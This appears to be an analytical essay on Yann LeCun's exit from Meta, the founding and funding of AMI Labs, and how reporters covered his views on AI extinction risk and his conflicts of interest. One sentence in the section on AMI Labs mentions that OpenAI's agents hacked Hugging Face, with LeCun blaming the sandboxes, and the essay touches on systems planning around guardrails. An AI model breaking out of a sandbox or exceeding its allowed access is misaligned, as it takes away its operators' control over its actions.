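### How he left

- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4, a language model that fell short of expectations, according to Smith.
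- June 2025: Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data. It also hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had reported to the chief product officer and now reported to Wang.
- October 2025: Meta cut about 600 AI jobs. Storyboard18 reported that the cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded.
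- 11 November: the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave and was in early talks to raise money.
- 19 November: LeCun confirmed it in public posts and in a memo to staff, which Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) described. Meta planned to become a partner of the new company.
- 18 December: he named Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive of AMI Labs. LeCun became executive chairman.
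- End of December: he left Meta.
- 10 March 2026: AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion.

FAIR's troubles began before the job cuts. Former employees told Fortune earlier in 2025 that the laboratory was "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured its commercial teams. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, Meta had also tightened control over what researchers could publish, and insiders said LeCun had considered leaving in the middle of the year.

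His new company raised about three quarters more than it had sought. In December, Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that the company wanted €500 million, or about $586 million. By March it had raised $1.03 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the valuation at $3.5 billion, excluding the new money. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) gave the same figure without that qualification. Including the new money, the valuation was about $4.5 billion, the figure in Sacra's *AMI Labs*, a profile for investors.

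If all the money bought new shares, the new investors own about 23% of AMI Labs, and its founders and any other earlier shareholders own the rest. A 10% stake would be worth about $450 million on paper.

Five investors co-led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office, Bezos Expeditions. Jones Day's *Advanced Machine Intelligence raises record $1.03 billion financing round* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, confirms the sum and the names. Sacra also lists Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Meta isn't on the list, and Smith had reported in December that it wouldn't invest.

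### What the departure stories were about

Eleven stories from November 2025 give an idea of how reporters explained the departure. Three are the articles by Smith, Storyboard18 and The Decoder. SiliconANGLE published *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) on 11 November and *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) eight days later. Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025) is a report by the news agency AFP, and Newsday carried one by the Associated Press. The others are the BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years*, Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*, heise's *Confirmed* and The Independent's *Meta loses Yann LeCun, its chief scientist* (2025).

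These eleven stories aren't a random sample, and several rely on the same reports by the Financial Times and Bloomberg, so the totals are only a rough guide. A story gets a "yes" for research against products if it contrasts long-term research with Meta's commercial work. It gets a "yes" for open models if it mentions that LeCun supports them.

| Story | Meta's change of strategy | Research against products | Doubts about language models | Extinction risk | Open models |
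|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SiliconANGLE, 11 November | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| SiliconANGLE, 19 November | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Channels TV (AFP) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Newsday (AP) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BBC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engadget | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| heise | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
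| The Independent | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Storyboard18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Total** | **10 of 11** | **6 of 11** | **10 of 11** | **1 of 11** | **2 of 11** |

(Engadget's "yes" for research against products is borderline. It relayed a Bloomberg report that LeCun had trouble getting resources for his projects while Meta concentrated on models to compete with its rivals.)

In announcing his departure, LeCun wrote that his research would be useful in many parts of the economy, only some of which overlapped with Meta's business, and that an independent company could spread it more widely. He also thanked Zuckerberg. Reporters had to infer the disagreement, and his later interviews suggest that they were roughly right.

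Some commentary made LeCun sound rather heroic. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, described Meta as desperate "to catch up with the herd". The Wall Street Journal titled its profile *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years. Now He Thinks Everyone Is Wrong* (2025). The headline was generous, since his prediction about what language models could never learn from text had already failed. The BBC provided some balance by quoting Gary Marcus, who accused LeCun of ignoring other people's work for years.

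Only the BBC mentioned extinction. It wrote that LeCun, unlike Hinton and Bengio, had cast doubt on the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and it repeated his phrase "preposterously ridiculous" from the 2023 Paris event. On 11 November, SiliconANGLE quoted his house-cat post about controlling AI smarter than people, but only to show that he thought superintelligence was a long way off.

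Leaving out extinction was reasonable, because he wasn't resigning over it, but leaving out open models was a bigger loss. Meta's plan to give its models away was the main reason to suspect that his job affected his opinion of extinction risk, and The Decoder reported that Meta was now turning towards more closed systems. Newsday reported that LeCun supported open models and that some safety advocates considered them too risky. Readers of the other nine stories wouldn't have learned that he and his employer might be starting to disagree about open models too.

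### A different story from Hinton's

From the first day, the press covered Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 as a story about AI's dangers. He said he had left so that he could talk about them without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He was also 75 and ready to retire. Later accounts tend to mention only the first reason. ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, a profile from LeCun's time at Meta, begins by saying that Hinton "quit a job at Google to speak out about the dangers of AI".

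A warning is more believable when the speaker has given up a good job to make it. LeCun's reassurance didn't gain credibility in the same way when he left Meta, and mostly didn't deserve to. He had been saying for years, while working at Meta, that AI wouldn't kill everyone, so nobody could present his departure as the moment he was finally free to say so.

But Hinton's departure from Google and LeCun's from Meta also show how the news favours a change of mind. Hinton had recently become much more worried about AI, which was news, while LeCun had not changed his view. LeCun's position still gave readers some information, because he kept it after leaving a company it suited. A reader could easily have heard that Hinton is worried after leaving Google and not know that LeCun is still calm after leaving Meta.

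The comparison with Hinton is limited because Hinton didn't go on to run an AI company, while LeCun went straight from Meta to a new one, with Meta as a planned partner.

### What he said about Meta on his way out

LeCun was much less polite about Meta by January 2026, when the Financial Times published a long interview with him. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* gives a detailed account. He said of Llama 4's published test scores, "Results were fudged a little bit." The team had used different models for different tests. If one version is best at mathematics and another at conversation, and a company reports the best score on each test, no single model achieved all the reported scores.

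LeCun said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and had sidelined the whole generative AI organization. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", but said he learned fast. LeCun also said that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult".

These remarks made good headlines. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* said the departing AI chief had confirmed the manipulation, and Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, led with the insult to Wang. "Confirmed" may be a little strong. Critics had accused Meta of gaming the tests as soon as Llama 4 came out, and LeCun had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so it would have been worth asking how he knew.

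A less quotable part of the interview was more relevant to extinction. LeCun said that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that language models were a dead end. He refused because of his "integrity as a scientist". This was an obvious reason to ask him whether anyone at Meta cared what he said about extinction, and whether the company's press office had arranged his interviews on the subject. In 2023 he had told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinions to some extent, and reporters could now have asked which ones. They don't seem to have asked any of these questions, and The Decoder's account of the interview doesn't mention extinction.

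Reporters could also have looked again at his old job title. The Wall Street Journal's profile reported that he had "largely become a figurehead". He hadn't been on the team that created Llama or taken part in its daily development. Former colleagues said he worked on his own projects and travelled to conferences, where he talked about Meta's AI glasses as well as his research. The German site heise remarked that Meta had benefited from being able to call him its chief scientist.

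In 2023, many readers would have taken "Meta's chief AI scientist" to mean someone who knew the company's most powerful systems from the inside. If the Journal is right, he knew less about them than the title implied, and more of his job was being visible. That weakens the authority the title gave him, but not his arguments about extinction, which never relied on inside knowledge of Llama. Some outlets missed the correction. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE still credited him with overseeing the development of the Llama series, and AFP's November report said he had led FAIR for all twelve years, although he stopped in 2018.

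### Did the job explain the opinion?

LeCun kept dismissing extinction risk after he left Meta. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all", and eleven days after the interview appeared he said in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. In late November he mocked the claim, just made by his former boss Wang, that superintelligence was arriving. This weakens the simple charge that he dismissed extinction because Meta paid him to, or at least because its money made doing so comfortable. If that were so, he might have become more worried after leaving, or gone quiet.

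LeCun hasn't changed his mind in the ten months since he left Meta, which is weak evidence against the charge that his job kept him unworried. Suppose a reader thought there was a 30% chance that the charge was true. If it was, there might still be a 60% chance that he would say the same things now, out of pride or habit or because of his new company, compared with 95% if he had believed them all along. The reader's 30% should then fall to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones give a modest result, because few people publicly abandon an opinion they have defended for years.

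LeCun's 2019 essay against fear of a robot takeover is probably better evidence. He worked at Facebook then, so he wasn't independent, but he published it more than three years before Meta had a Llama model to give away, so he can't have written it to protect that strategy.

The other is what happened as Meta became less committed to openness. In November 2025, during his last weeks there, LeCun was still accusing people of using AI scares to regulate open models out of existence. Meta's interest in that argument had weakened and his enthusiasm hadn't. (Meta still had open models on the market, so its interest hadn't disappeared.)

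His quarrel with Meta over language models also helps his credibility, though less than it seems to. It shows he was willing to contradict his employer about its most expensive project. But he and Meta agreed about extinction, so we can't tell from the quarrel what he would have done if the company had wanted him to sound worried.

His departure can't test one version of the charge. People tend to choose employers whose interests suit their opinions, and employers choose people in the same way, so LeCun would naturally keep an opinion he had brought to the job. He also helped persuade Zuckerberg to release models openly, so part of Meta's interest in playing down extinction risk came from him.

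### A company that needs language models to fall short

LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end annoyed his colleagues at Meta, but it now helps AMI Labs raise money. The company is building world models as an alternative, and investors have less reason to fund an alternative if language models can do everything.

When LeCun criticized language models in 2023 and 2024, he was saying something that hurt his employer, Meta, which gave listeners a reason to think he meant it. The same criticism in 2026, after he left Meta, is weaker evidence of his sincerity. His technical argument is as good or bad as it was before, and his record of predictions is still the best way to judge it.

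His financial interest also changed before he left Meta. In October 2025 he told a symposium at MIT that world models would be the dominant design within three to five years and that nobody "in their right mind" would then use today's kind of language model. By 14 November, the Journal was reporting that he had been recruiting colleagues and speaking to investors. Some of his remarks that autumn may already have been part of his pitch for the new company.

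His estimates for world models also seem to have become more optimistic. Smith wrote in November that LeCun had said they might take about a decade to mature. In the January interview, LeCun expected "baby" versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years after that, though he said there might be "an obstacle we're not seeing yet". He may have learned something encouraging from his research, but the shorter estimate would also appeal more to investors.

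It is harder to say how the company affects his views on extinction. AMI Labs benefits if governments don't slow AI down, and he told Forlini that executives who talk about AI killing everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" for the industry. He is now an owner in that industry. But a company selling an alternative to language models could also profit from fear of them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, LeCun could have said that language models were too dangerous to use as agents and that his design would be safer. Instead, in the interview he mostly blamed the sandboxes, which was a criticism of a competitor's engineers more than of its technology.

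The new company raises a more awkward question about his argument than about his motives. When he announced it, he said its systems would understand the physical world, remember things over time, reason, and plan complicated series of actions. A year earlier, he had told the Wall Street Journal that AI was dumber than a cat because it lacked the same four abilities, and that this was why he didn't expect it to become a threat soon. If AMI Labs succeeds, that reason will no longer hold, and his reassurance will depend entirely on his claim that people can build such machines to obey.

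Eight of the eleven departure stories repeated all or part of his list of abilities, but none connected it with his reason for thinking AI wasn't dangerous. A reporter who wants to ask LeCun about extinction could start with that connection and ask what AMI Labs has done to make sure its systems can't plan their way around a guardrail.

### What readers learned about the new stake

LeCun expects readers to consider other people's interests. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted his advice about executives who predict mass unemployment: "Don't listen to CEOs." He said they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell." Fortune introduced him as a former Meta AI chief. He now chairs a company that gains if those products disappoint, though LeBrun is its chief executive.

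He did the same thing in October, when he told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and pointed out that Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Forlini also gave the other side, reporting that Amodei denies being an effective altruist and that Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views. Forlini first mentions AMI Labs after all of LeCun's criticism of Amodei, as the company with offices around the corner from the café where they are drinking tea. Readers weighing Amodei's family ties might have liked to know sooner that LeCun is building a rival kind of AI.

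Formal biographical notes have mostly stated his affiliations plainly. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, includes a note giving his post at AMI Labs, his professorship and his former job at Meta. When NYU (2026) publicised his January interview with the New York Times, it called him a pioneering researcher who was urging the industry towards systems that better understand the physical world, but didn't mention that he had just started a company to build them.

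The best example is Constantin (2026), *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, in The Next Web. It reported that LeCun had told CNBC in June that Elon Musk's company xAI was "kind of a failure" and that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. The headline ended, "He's also selling the alternative," and the line below it explained that his own $1 billion startup was betting that the whole approach was wrong. Readers therefore saw both his opinion and the reason to be careful with it before they reached the body of the article.

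Anyone can see why a businessman might predict trouble for his competitors. When Constantin retold the Fortune interview in October, the line under the headline said only that AMI Labs "is building world models for industry". That disclosure is useful, but few readers could work out from it what world models have to do with extinction.

Ten days later, LeCun spoke in Seoul at a discussion of international cooperation on industrial AI. Park identified him in her first sentence as the chairman of AMI Labs and reported at the end that he had founded it after leaving Meta. She quoted him as saying that robots would need a completely new kind of AI system, one that predicts the next action as a person does. She didn't say what AMI Labs makes, so readers couldn't tell from the article that he was describing his own product.
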